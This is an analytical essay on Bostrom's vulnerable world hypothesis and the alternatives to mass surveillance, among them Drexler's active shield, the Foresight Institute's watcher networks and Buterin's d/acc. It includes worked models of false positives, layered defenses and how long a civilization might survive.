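# Decentralized Defense Against Catastrophic Technology Risks Without a Surveillance State

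## Why do some argue that dangerous technology requires watching everyone?

Decentralized defense against catastrophic technology is protection that many independent parties provide, with no single authority able to see or control everything. Laboratories that vet their customers, companies that harden their software, insurers, standards bodies and cities with good air filtration could all contribute. Some future technology, perhaps in biology or artificial intelligence, could let a few people cause destruction that once took an army. Some argue instead that only a surveillance state could cope with such a technology, because it could watch everyone closely enough to stop almost any forbidden act before it happens.

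*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest statement of the rival view. Bostrom argues that if certain dangerous technologies are possible, only very intensive monitoring would give civilization a general ability to survive their invention. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also does not recommend surveillance all things considered, which his critics sometimes miss.

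### The urn and the easy bomb

Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a technology that cannot be uninvented once it is drawn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

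In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his main illustration, Bostrom supposes that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, all widely available, had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret, because persuading colleagues to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would have set dismissed physicists guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method on their own. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities burn, people abandon the rest, and governments enforce a ban on the materials with informants, raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

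The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. Under this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. First, states cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely enough that many actors want money, power or comfort, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

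Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5 percent of humanity. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction, at a level of harm he thought could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

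Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what drives the destruction. In a Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes," a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual," the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, is enough to bring disaster. The harder the technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the case might not qualify. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions from one release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

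Type-2 vulnerabilities arise from bad incentives, even if nobody wants ruin. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors, usually states, stand to gain from an enormously destructive act. Nuclear rivals would be in this position if whoever struck first could wipe out the other's arsenal. In Type-2b, a great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up, as they would if the climate were so sensitive to greenhouse gases that emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. Type-0 covers bad luck, in which well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology after ordinary scrutiny and are wrong about the risk. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test illustrates how this could happen. Its yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because its designers overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope.

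The case for watching everyone rests mostly on Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as a city-destroying bomb that someone could make at a kitchen table, because such an attack has to be stopped beforehand. Polluters can be held accountable for their emissions afterward, and it does no great harm if a few escape notice. Where states themselves are the danger, monitoring citizens does not help much, and Bostrom allows that it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their populations.

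### Four routes to stability

Four changes could in principle stabilize a vulnerable world: restricted technological development, a narrower range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two hold only limited promise.

Nick Bostrom argues that a general halt to technology would require ending nearly all invention everywhere, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He considers selective restraint more sensible. For instance, he would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could make weapons-grade uranium easier to produce. He also favors developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, a principle called differential technological development that proposals for decentralized defense also draw on. But he expects these measures mainly to delay the danger.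 They don't provide lasting protection if defenses are much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep their advantage even after the technology matures.

Changing people's motives may do little to reduce Type-1 risk. Some Type-1 technologies would need only one willing user, so shrinking the apocalyptic residual wouldn't help against them unless it shrank to zero. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He bases this on the fact that nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require. He spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale, so he treats a requirement of between 1 and 10 people as about as likely as one of between 1,000 and 10,000.

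Suppose, for illustration, that the residual is 8,000 people, or one in every million alive. Devastation follows if the technology requires 8,000 destroyers or fewer, a range that spans 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the residual to 4,000 shortens that range to 3.6 orders of magnitude and lowers the risk by about 8 percent. This assumes that the probabilities for the number of destroyers required are spread evenly across orders of magnitude. Someone with firm reasons to expect a technology that needs thousands of users would get a very different answer.

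Other countermeasures also fail as general solutions. Secrecy fails when others rediscover the idea. Controlling materials works for plutonium but would not work if a weapon could be made from something as common as glass. Deterrence does not stop people who are willing to die, and one careful laboratory cannot make up for a careless one elsewhere. That leaves policing and governance, and Bostrom argues that some vulnerabilities would require both. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps to respect a constitutional right to privacy, would endanger everyone else. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

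He also concedes that narrower measures could help. A few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. Laboratories could run background checks on staff, and funders could promote outbreak monitoring and better air filters. He writes that anyone trying to stabilize the world in practice might prudently begin with steps like these. But he cautions that they cover only certain scenarios and that the protection might be temporary.

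### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. Anything suspicious goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches the feed and decides whether to ask the wearer for an explanation over the audio link, request a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and human overseers watch the officers.

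He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP, and savings on ordinary crime might pay for it. In one variation, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags.

No government could build a system for watching everyone overnight, and it might have only days or hours of warning about a vulnerability, for example if a blogger explains how anyone could misuse a result that a laboratory published the week before. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch the system on.

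He writes in his paper that he will say "almost nothing" about the general downsides of surveillance and world government because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the objections are weak. A single paragraph later lists several, including despots safe from rebellion, conformity among people who know they are on the record, and a world government that the wrong ideology could capture permanently. He says the hypothesis gives a reason in favor of surveillance whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it.

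### Looking for one person in a million

Even someone who accepted the goal would have to ask how well the surveillance could work. A system that screens everyone for something almost nobody does will mostly flag innocent people. In another hypothetical example, one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is dangerous, and a detector catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

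| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,920 | about 8 million |
| Not flagged | 80 | about 7.99 billion |

About one in a thousand people this detector flags is a real threat. Bostrom supposes that after losing a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Locking up everyone the detector flags would mean imprisoning about a thousand innocent people for every plotter, ten times that ratio.

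The assumed error rate is optimistic. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, told the US Congress that it considered 0.1 percent unachievable in practice, in a letter quoted in Jensen, Rattigan and Blau's *Information Awareness* (2003). The assumed number of dangerous people may also be too high. Schneier on Security's *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* used the same one in a million against an American program for screening travelers, but Sageman's *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021) puts new "global neojihadis" in Western countries at about 3 per 100 million people a year. That figure covers one kind of terrorist and only each year's newcomers, so it doesn't measure the size of the apocalyptic residual, but it suggests how rare dangerous people can be. A 2008 US National Research Council report, quoted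 by the technology blog The Noisy Channel (2008), judged the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The report's appendix, the National Academies' *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), describes a real tension between such data mining and privacy, and treats the consequences of false positives as a separate concern.

Collecting more data on each person can produce more false alerts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching any one attribute, and so matches 5 on average. Because any 15 matches trigger a flag, the probability of flagging an innocent person is about 0.0226 percent, or 226 false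 alerts in a city of a million, even though the chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is only around 1 in 10^35. Doubling the attributes to 2,000 while leaving the threshold at 15 would, by the same formula, flag about 8 percent of innocent people. An operator could raise the threshold, but Pollanen's model covers only innocent people, so it can't be used to estimate how many real plotters a higher threshold would miss.

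The best reply to this arithmetic is that a sensible system would screen people more than once. Jensen and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, argue that the usual critique assumes a system that looks at each record in isolation, gives a yes-or-no verdict and screens only once. A better design would rank people by degree of suspicion, use the links between them, and closely examine only those near the top. In their simulation, this greatly improved accuracy, and the later stages needed much less data. They describe their model as extremely simple and meant for illustration. The links may also help least in the case that worries Bostrom most, because a person who works alone has few connections that would raise suspicion.

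If a second, independent check that is equally accurate examines everyone the detector flagged, false alarms fall from 8 million to about 8,000, and about half of the people still flagged are dangerous. These results depend on the second check being independent, because a test that reads the same signals will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

The Panopticon already includes stages of this sort, and a first alarm only prompts an officer to glance at the wearer's feed. If the detector raised its 8 million false alarms every day and each took ten minutes to clear, the daily work would come to about 1.3 million hours, or some 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a world government could afford. False alarms alone are therefore not enough to rule out the proposal. They are a much stronger objection to the cruder fallback that Bostrom mentions for states without universal monitoring,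 which is to jail people in advance whenever unreliable indicators put their chance of attempting a city-destroying act above 1 percent.

Missed plotters are the harder problem. Each added stage clears some guilty people along with the innocent, and in the example the number who get away rises from 80 to about 160. Even 80 is too many by Bostrom's own logarithmic reasoning. A detector that catches 99 percent of plotters would cut the active destroyers from 8,000 to 80, but this only shortens the distance from 3.9 orders of magnitude to 1.9, leaving about half the risk. To miss fewer than one person in 8,000, it would have to catch nearly 99.99 percent. This is why Bostrom repeatedly calls for "extremely high reliability". It also weakens the case for a half-built version, since people would lose their privacy as soon as they put on the tag, but much of the safety would arrive only as the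 misses approached zero.

### When the center is the danger

The older objection to a surveillance state is that it could abuse its power. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom co-edited. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 percent probability, which he admits is a guess, that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He worries that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify world government, so that "unification itself is the greater threat". In an earlier outline of the chapter, on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and China began to loosen after Mao. Freer rivals abroad also helped to undo such regimes, and a world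 state would have no rivals. The careers charity 80,000 Hours now treats the danger as a problem in its own right, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, argues that a government charged with preventing every catastrophe must first stay in power, which gives it a motive to hunt down dissent. The essay guesses, without survey evidence, that at least 15 percent of humanity would strongly resent and resist such a regime, so a campaign to kill its opponents could reach Bostrom's own threshold for devastation. The historical evidence is firmer. Many of the deadliest events on record were governments killing or starving people inside their own borders, whereas nobody has yet discovered a "black ball" technology.

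In an endnote, Bostrom considers regimes that jointly devastate civilization by harming their own populations, which he counts as a special case of a Type-2a vulnerability. He imagines a centralized AI police force removing the fear of revolt that now restrains such regimes, but adds that it would probably also weaken their motive, since they could hold power without killing. On this account, policing technology that removes one vulnerability might create another.

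Surveillance could also create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Expanding surveillance would create more such people, whose existence would then justify more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković supports it with a novel and general scholarship on totalitarian psychology, not with measurements of who turns to mass violence. Bostrom's arithmetic also suggests that the effect on Type-1 risk would be small. If halving the residual lowers that risk by only 5 or 10 percent, doubling it should raise the risk by about as little. The effect would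 matter more for attacks that need many participants. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework and agrees that an unlucky world might need a Panopticon.

Robin Hanson, another economist, questioned the premise that individuals and small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, he said he had yet to see a data series showing this, whether for guns, germs or hacking. He cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of weapon lethality and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Hanson also found the paper unbalanced, arguing that anyone who searches the far future for unfamiliar benefits of governance should search equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He added that policy built around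 extreme cases tends to be bad. He still favored improving the capacities of governance, so that societies can have more of its benefits with fewer of its harms.

A flat trend is good evidence about existing technologies but weaker evidence about inventions nobody has made, and on this point Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sides with Bostrom. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had long experience with weapons and insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen, a scientist, also imagines a planet with magnesium sands and carbon dioxide air, where fire is unknown until someone learns enough chemistry to start one that consumes everything, though he has not checked the chemistry in detail. He calls such inventions "recipes for ruin". Yet he finds the Panopticon an extreme remedy, suspects that there are other solutions, and asks whether anyone could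 design surveillance with strong guarantees for liberty.

Bostrom gives two answers to the objection that a central surveillance authority is itself dangerous. The first is that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a reckless one begun in a panic. The second is that even if surveillance raised that risk on balance, the protection might be worth it, because no milder option would work for some technologies. The first argument depends on the project staying careful for decades, under governments its founders did not choose, and Bostrom offers no evidence on how often that happens.

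The claim about milder options is harder to dismiss. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that cheap vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered plague just as well as a police state could. A commenter replied that calling a technology a black ball already assumes that such protection has failed. The author answered that surveillance is then necessary only because of how the term is defined.

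Bostrom and Nielsen both have a point, and they agree that a technology's danger depends partly on the defenses against it. Bostrom writes that a vulnerability closes once technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop attacks from causing unacceptable damage. Whether a given pathogen is a black ball therefore depends on the available vaccines, filters and hospitals. Nielsen similarly says that fire became easier to live with once there were fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. The argument for watching everyone holds for technologies that are easy to use, devastating, and beyond any affordable defense for as long as they exist. Bostrom suspects that nuclear weapons may be beyond affordable defense, though they are not easy to make. He gives no estimate of how many future technologies would have all three properties.

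## What do the proposals for decentralized defense say?

Proposals for protecting people without a surveillance state predate Bostrom's argument for considering such a state. The first ones, in the 1980s, grew out of worries about microscopic machines, and later ones involve vaccines, air filters and software. Their proponents distrust central authority, although the earliest plan relied on one alliance of countries staying far ahead of everyone else.

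### An immune system for machines

The idea goes back to engineer K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom. Drexler feared that a careless or malicious builder might release "replicators", tiny machines that would copy themselves as bacteria do. He accepted that totalitarian policing could keep anyone from building them independently, but he thought such policing by anything like a modern government would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". He also doubted that people could stay perfectly vigilant forever.

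Drexler proposed an "active shield", an automated defense that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Because intelligent enemies would design the attacks, the shield would have to withstand much more than accidents. He wanted engineers, biologists and hobbyists to test threats against shields in sealed laboratories, then try the best shields in Earthlike environments in space.

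Drexler had no design to offer, so he argued from precedent. Cells destroy invading viruses, bodies fight off bacteria, and police forces contain criminals. In each case the two sides use similar means, and the defender has the advantage of home ground, with prepared positions and stockpiled resources. Drexler concedes that such defenses have often failed. These failures matter more for catastrophes than he allows, because a species can survive a plague that kills a third of its members, even though that toll is more than twice Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

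Drexler's plan was also far from decentralized. He expected a "leading force", which he hoped would be cooperating democracies, to master the technology first and probably stop its opponents from catching up. The shield would then face only what attackers could gather in secret. He rejected a balance of power because a lag of a single day could be fatal. He wanted checks and balances on the leading force and public scrutiny of it, but his shield was safest if that force already had a decisive lead.

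*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed a more general principle, differential technological development, which calls for delaying harmful technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. The order of invention matters because an engineered virus is much less dangerous if a fast way of making vaccines already exists. The principle doesn't specify who should set the order, so a world government could follow it as easily as a group of charities.

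### Two traps and a network of suspicious watchers

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) for the Foresight Institute, a California organization concerned with emerging technologies. To keep the active shield without relying on a dominant power, they imagined automated watchers that monitor one another as well as the outside world and act at once against any watcher that malfunctions.

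*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter in a later online book from the Foresight Institute, explains why the watchers should be independent. The first of the two traps it describes is "small kills all", in which technology becomes so cheap and widespread that fewer and fewer people can cause greater and greater destruction. Building a nuclear weapon takes a large project and special materials, but students now routinely use the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Bostrom's "easy nukes" are an extreme case of the same danger.

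The other trap is creating a single point of failure. A world government powerful enough to stop every dangerous individual would consist of individuals, some of them perhaps malicious, and its reach would amplify any harm they did. The more power it held, the harder people would compete to capture it. Even honest leaders would be targets for extortion. Trying to create such a government could start a war, since nuclear powers that feared a takeover might strike first. The Foresight chapter warns that a world government might destroy both itself and civilization, whereas Caplan feared a lasting world tyranny.

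The chapter proposes a "mutually suspicious" network of shields. Sensors would collect encrypted data on activities that could produce weapons, and software would search the data for warning signs everyone had agreed on beforehand. People would see nothing unless the software found such a sign, in which case machines would step in to stop the activity. Many independent parties would run parts of the network under published rules, and if one part went rogue, the others would combine to shut it down. Peterson and colleagues compare the network's monitoring with two other styles, one run from above and one open to everybody.

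This design still involves pervasive automated surveillance. Satellites can spot much of what goes into a nuclear weapons program, but making a pathogen takes only a small laboratory and general-purpose equipment. Peterson and colleagues say that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. The Foresight chapter warns that even homes might not remain private and says, "We should be aghast at the degree of surveillance and enforcement considered here." Its authors consider such systems because they expect them to arrive anyway and want them to have internal controls. They also admit to a "great fear" that an active shield would amount to a permanent military takeover.

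The network might record nearly as much as Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. It improves on the Panopticon by changing who can read the recordings and who commands the response, but this is hard to guarantee. If one party's drones attack people, the other parties can see it and react, but they may be unable to detect a watcher secretly leaking private data. The arrangement also fails if most of the watchers collude.

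Introducing these defenses would also be dangerous. Engineers could simulate advanced nanotechnology long before anyone could build it, which would give them time to design defenses. But whoever finished building a defense first might attack before rivals had their own, and fear of this could tempt a rival to attack even earlier. Peterson and colleagues favor having every party deploy its shield at the same moment, but they see no simple way to arrange this.

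They also argue that a system that detects and defeats a nanotechnology attack is much more achievable than one that prevents anybody from attempting it. Later proposals build on this distinction. Defeating an attack can also require less knowledge of what people do in private. For example, an air filter removes a virus whether or not anyone knows who released it.

### Buterin's case for defense

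Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain together), built a program around protection of this kind. He wrote *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) in November 2023 in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shared much of their enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wrote that, for effective altruists, d/acc is a rebranding of differential technological development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He had seen too many plans to save the world that relied on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

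His central argument is that free societies do best where defense is easy. Switzerland gives great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he attributes its survival partly to its mountains. Mountains also protected the self-governing peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. He considers the open Eurasian steppe, where invasion was easy, the opposite of a political utopia. Technology could give other societies the kind of protection the Swiss get from terrain. Drexler had earlier suggested an automatic missile defense that would fire at any mass launch, whoever ordered it. He compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which protects both sides.

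Buterin also argues that defense could reduce the demand for coercion. Secure computers give governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and fast vaccines give them less reason to go after people who spread a disease. Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all, then rule by the strongest.

A few well-chosen regions cannot establish that easy defense generally favors freedom, and Buterin (2025) supplies a counterexample in a follow-up essay, *d/acc*. He says he wants defense like Switzerland's, unlike "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were excellent defenses, but few people could afford one, and they protected lords from their own peasants as well as from invaders. Easy defense seems to favor freedom only where ordinary people can obtain it, which helps explain why Buterin emphasizes cheap devices and open-source designs so heavily.

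He divides defense into four kinds. Two concern the physical world: infrastructure that keeps working through a war or disaster, and protection against disease. The other two concern information. Cyber defense deals with attacks such as hacking, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. "Info defense" deals with harder cases such as misinformation. His favorite example of info defense is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that displays corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

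The 2025 essay imagines how this might look in 2042. A new virus appears, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Filters already clean the air in most buildings. About 60 percent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home when they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months. Buterin invented these numbers, so they are not evidence that the plan would work. He wants a defense that works even if a large minority ignore the advice, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon has to catch almost every plotter.

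### Dropping one part of the program

Buterin defends the combination by asking what happens to people who adopt only two of its three parts.

| Part left out | What remains | What Buterin expects to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Everyone builds powerful technology, whether or not it protects anyone | Attack stays easier than defense, so catastrophe remains a constant risk, or a self-appointed protector takes over permanently |
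| Decentralized | A central authority develops and controls the protection | The center often causes the danger itself |
| Acceleration | Societies try to stay safe by slowing technology or growth | People lose large benefits, and whoever cheats most successfully gets ahead |

His evidence on central control comes from Covid. He says that research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge airborne spread, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates produced a lasting backlash. The origin of the virus remains disputed, and the World Health Organization in his example was more slow than tyrannical. The example still illustrates a weakness of central direction, since one body's mistake can misinform the whole world at once.

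Buterin acknowledges that nuclear non-proliferation, which has worked so far, is an important exception to the argument against slowing down. He replies that such restraint can't work forever. But a delay of several decades would be very valuable if people used it to build defenses.

Buterin also cites nine polls he ran on social media, which asked whether people would rather see one organization monopolize advanced AI for ten years or see everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay every time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so their dislike of central control is no surprise. The results are also awkward for d/acc because the respondents preferred slowing down, an approach Buterin considers unstable.

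Decentralization also takes continual work. Buterin says one program, Prysm, came to run more than 70 percent of an important part of Ethereum's network. Its share fell below 45 percent after a deliberate effort by the community. He doubts that a similar effort could keep many superintelligent AI systems in balance, since the strongest might improve itself faster than the others could catch up. Nielsen shares this doubt, noting that information industries often end up with one dominant winner.

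### The missing business model

Buterin wrote in 2023 that the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to the right technologies. Nielsen asks what market changes would lead to them, and finds no answer in Buterin's essay. He considers this an open question for differential technological development generally, which would include Bostrom's version. Safety is often a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies tend to supply too little. Nielsen says the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

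Computer security supports his point, because it shows that a protective technology can exist for decades without protecting many people. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. Adoption stalled because a multi-trillion-dollar industry already relied on less secure systems. A new company gains little by adopting the techniques, since attackers usually prefer bigger targets, and once it is big it can afford to manage its weaknesses without fixing them.

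Buterin's second essay gives a partial answer. Besides legal liability, he proposes new ways to fund public goods. One is quadratic funding, which adds matching money to private donations and favors projects with many donors. He concedes the common criticism that it becomes a popularity contest and neglects unglamorous work. In a newer scheme, "deep funding", jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some result, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other comparisons. These methods could help donors spend money well, but they don't settle who should provide the money or why a company selling a risky product would choose to make it safer.

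### Five kinds of measure, and a dispute about delay

A working system would therefore need more than inventions. The measures on offer fall into five kinds:

- Protective technology, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, makes attacks less harmful or more expensive.
- Limited-disclosure checks answer an agreed question, for example whether a DNA order contains part of a dangerous virus, without exposing the rest of the customer's data.
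- Incentives, such as liability and insurance, make carelessness costly to the people responsible for it.
- Shared standards spell out what careful work requires, so that customers and competitors can tell who is doing it.
- Distributed oversight gives several independent bodies the power to find failures and have them corrected.

Lawsuits and standards will influence a company that wants to stay in business, but not someone who wants to destroy civilization. A check can stop such a person only if their project depends on a supplier who carries out the check. Protective technology works without the attacker's cooperation, but it must be in place before the attack.

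The main dispute is whether defense can replace efforts to slow dangerous work or only supplement them. Drexler thought that attempts to halt nanotechnology would fail, but he wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" until the shields were ready. Bostrom's principle also includes delay. Buterin's first essay barely discussed delay beyond a general appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence, and AI safety advocates objected that defenses might not be ready in time.

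In 2025 Buterin said that if liability rules proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week. Each approval would apply to all the chips, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. The three bodies would not need to know what anyone was computing, but they would have the power to shut down most of the world's AI hardware, which is in tension with the program's goal of decentralization. Buterin regards the measure as a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

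Nielsen doubts that a temporary delay would always be enough. He finds d/acc very sensible if his "recipes for ruin" don't exist. If they do, he considers it a good start but says it leaves out how to avoid discovering them, which may be the only protection. A pause of a year or two could be enforced by controlling a few kinds of hardware. Keeping a simple recipe undiscovered forever could require monitoring research everywhere, which would bring back much of the surveillance that decentralized defense is supposed to make unnecessary.

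## When can defense without a central authority work in theory?

When many separate parties run a defense, some attempts will get through. How much harm follows depends on how many people are able to attack, how many of them try, and how often an attempt gets past everything in its way. A simple illustrative model multiplies these quantities, with one factor for every layer of defense:

*catastrophes per year = capable actors × share who try each year × chance of passing layer 1 × chance of passing layer 2 × ...*

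Suppose 10,000 people could make a dangerous pathogen and one in a thousand of them tries each year, for a total of ten attempts a year. Companies that sell DNA screen orders, laboratories control who uses their equipment, and air filters keep a released pathogen from spreading. If each of these three layers stops 90 percent of the attempts that reach it, and they fail independently, there will be an average of one catastrophe a century.

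The protection from multiple layers depends mostly on the layers failing independently. If each layer still stopped 90 percent of attempts, but one attempt in twenty exploited a flaw common to all of them, at least 5 percent of attempts would get through no matter how many layers there were.

| Layers | Catastrophes per year if layers fail independently | Catastrophes per year with the shared flaw |
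|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

With the shared flaw, a catastrophe happens about every two years, no matter how many layers the defenders add. Inspectors who tested each layer separately would miss the flaw, because each layer stops 90 percent with or without it. For example, if DNA sellers and hospital tests both rely on the same list of known pathogens, both will miss a new one. AI developers who stack several safety techniques face the same problem, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques against seven ways of failing to see how much the failures overlap.

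The main theoretical attraction of decentralized defense is that several layers can be highly reliable together even if none is especially good alone. Four independent layers that each stop 90 percent of threats would together stop 99.99 percent, which is about the reliability that Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would need from a single system.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how well layered defenses work when AI multiplies the number of attacks. If each of n defenses fails with probability p, an attempt passes all of them with probability pⁿ, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. With ten weak defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that any of five independent attempts succeeds is about one in a thousand. By the same formula, a thousand times as many attempts would require only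 about eight more defenses to keep the risk at that level.

Attackers who learn are harder to stop. In the worst case Lohn considers, an attacker learns to beat each defense after one failure, so ten defenses fall in twenty attempts. Defenders then have to notice the failed attempts and repair what the attacker broke. In one of his examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses that each take 20 attempts on average to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected. The chance that anyone gets through undetected is below 5 percent, and doubling the number of defenses or the detection rate cuts it to around one in 100 million. He assumes that attackers don't share what they learn and that defenders fix every broken layer after each detection. A company that refuses a suspicious order without telling anyone doesn't meet the second assumption, because the customer can try elsewhere.

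### How long could a civilization last?

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos modeled how long a technical civilization could survive once many of its members had the means to end it. In his model, E is the number of people or groups who control such means, and P is the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

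To get a sense of E, Sotos counted the people who wrote papers indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If an invention gave 10,000 people the power to end civilization, and each had a one in 10 million chance of using it in a given year, civilization's median survival time would be about 700 years. The chance of disaster within the first ten years would be 1 percent. With a million such people, each would have to be a hundred times less likely to act for these figures to stay the same.

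These figures depend on assumptions. The author count covers people with the training, and Sotos says that far fewer engineer organisms. He chose his values of P without measuring them. He also assumes that the weapon never fails once triggered, so in his model a defense can help only by reducing E.

Under Sotos's formula, layers of defense that stopped all but one attempt in a thousand would extend the 700 years to 700,000. But this holds only while E, the number of capable people, stays constant. If E rises by 2 percent a year, Sotos's correction for growth gives a median survival time of about 135 years without the defenses and 480 with them. The thousandfold improvement adds less than 350 years because compound growth eventually overwhelms any fixed level of protection.

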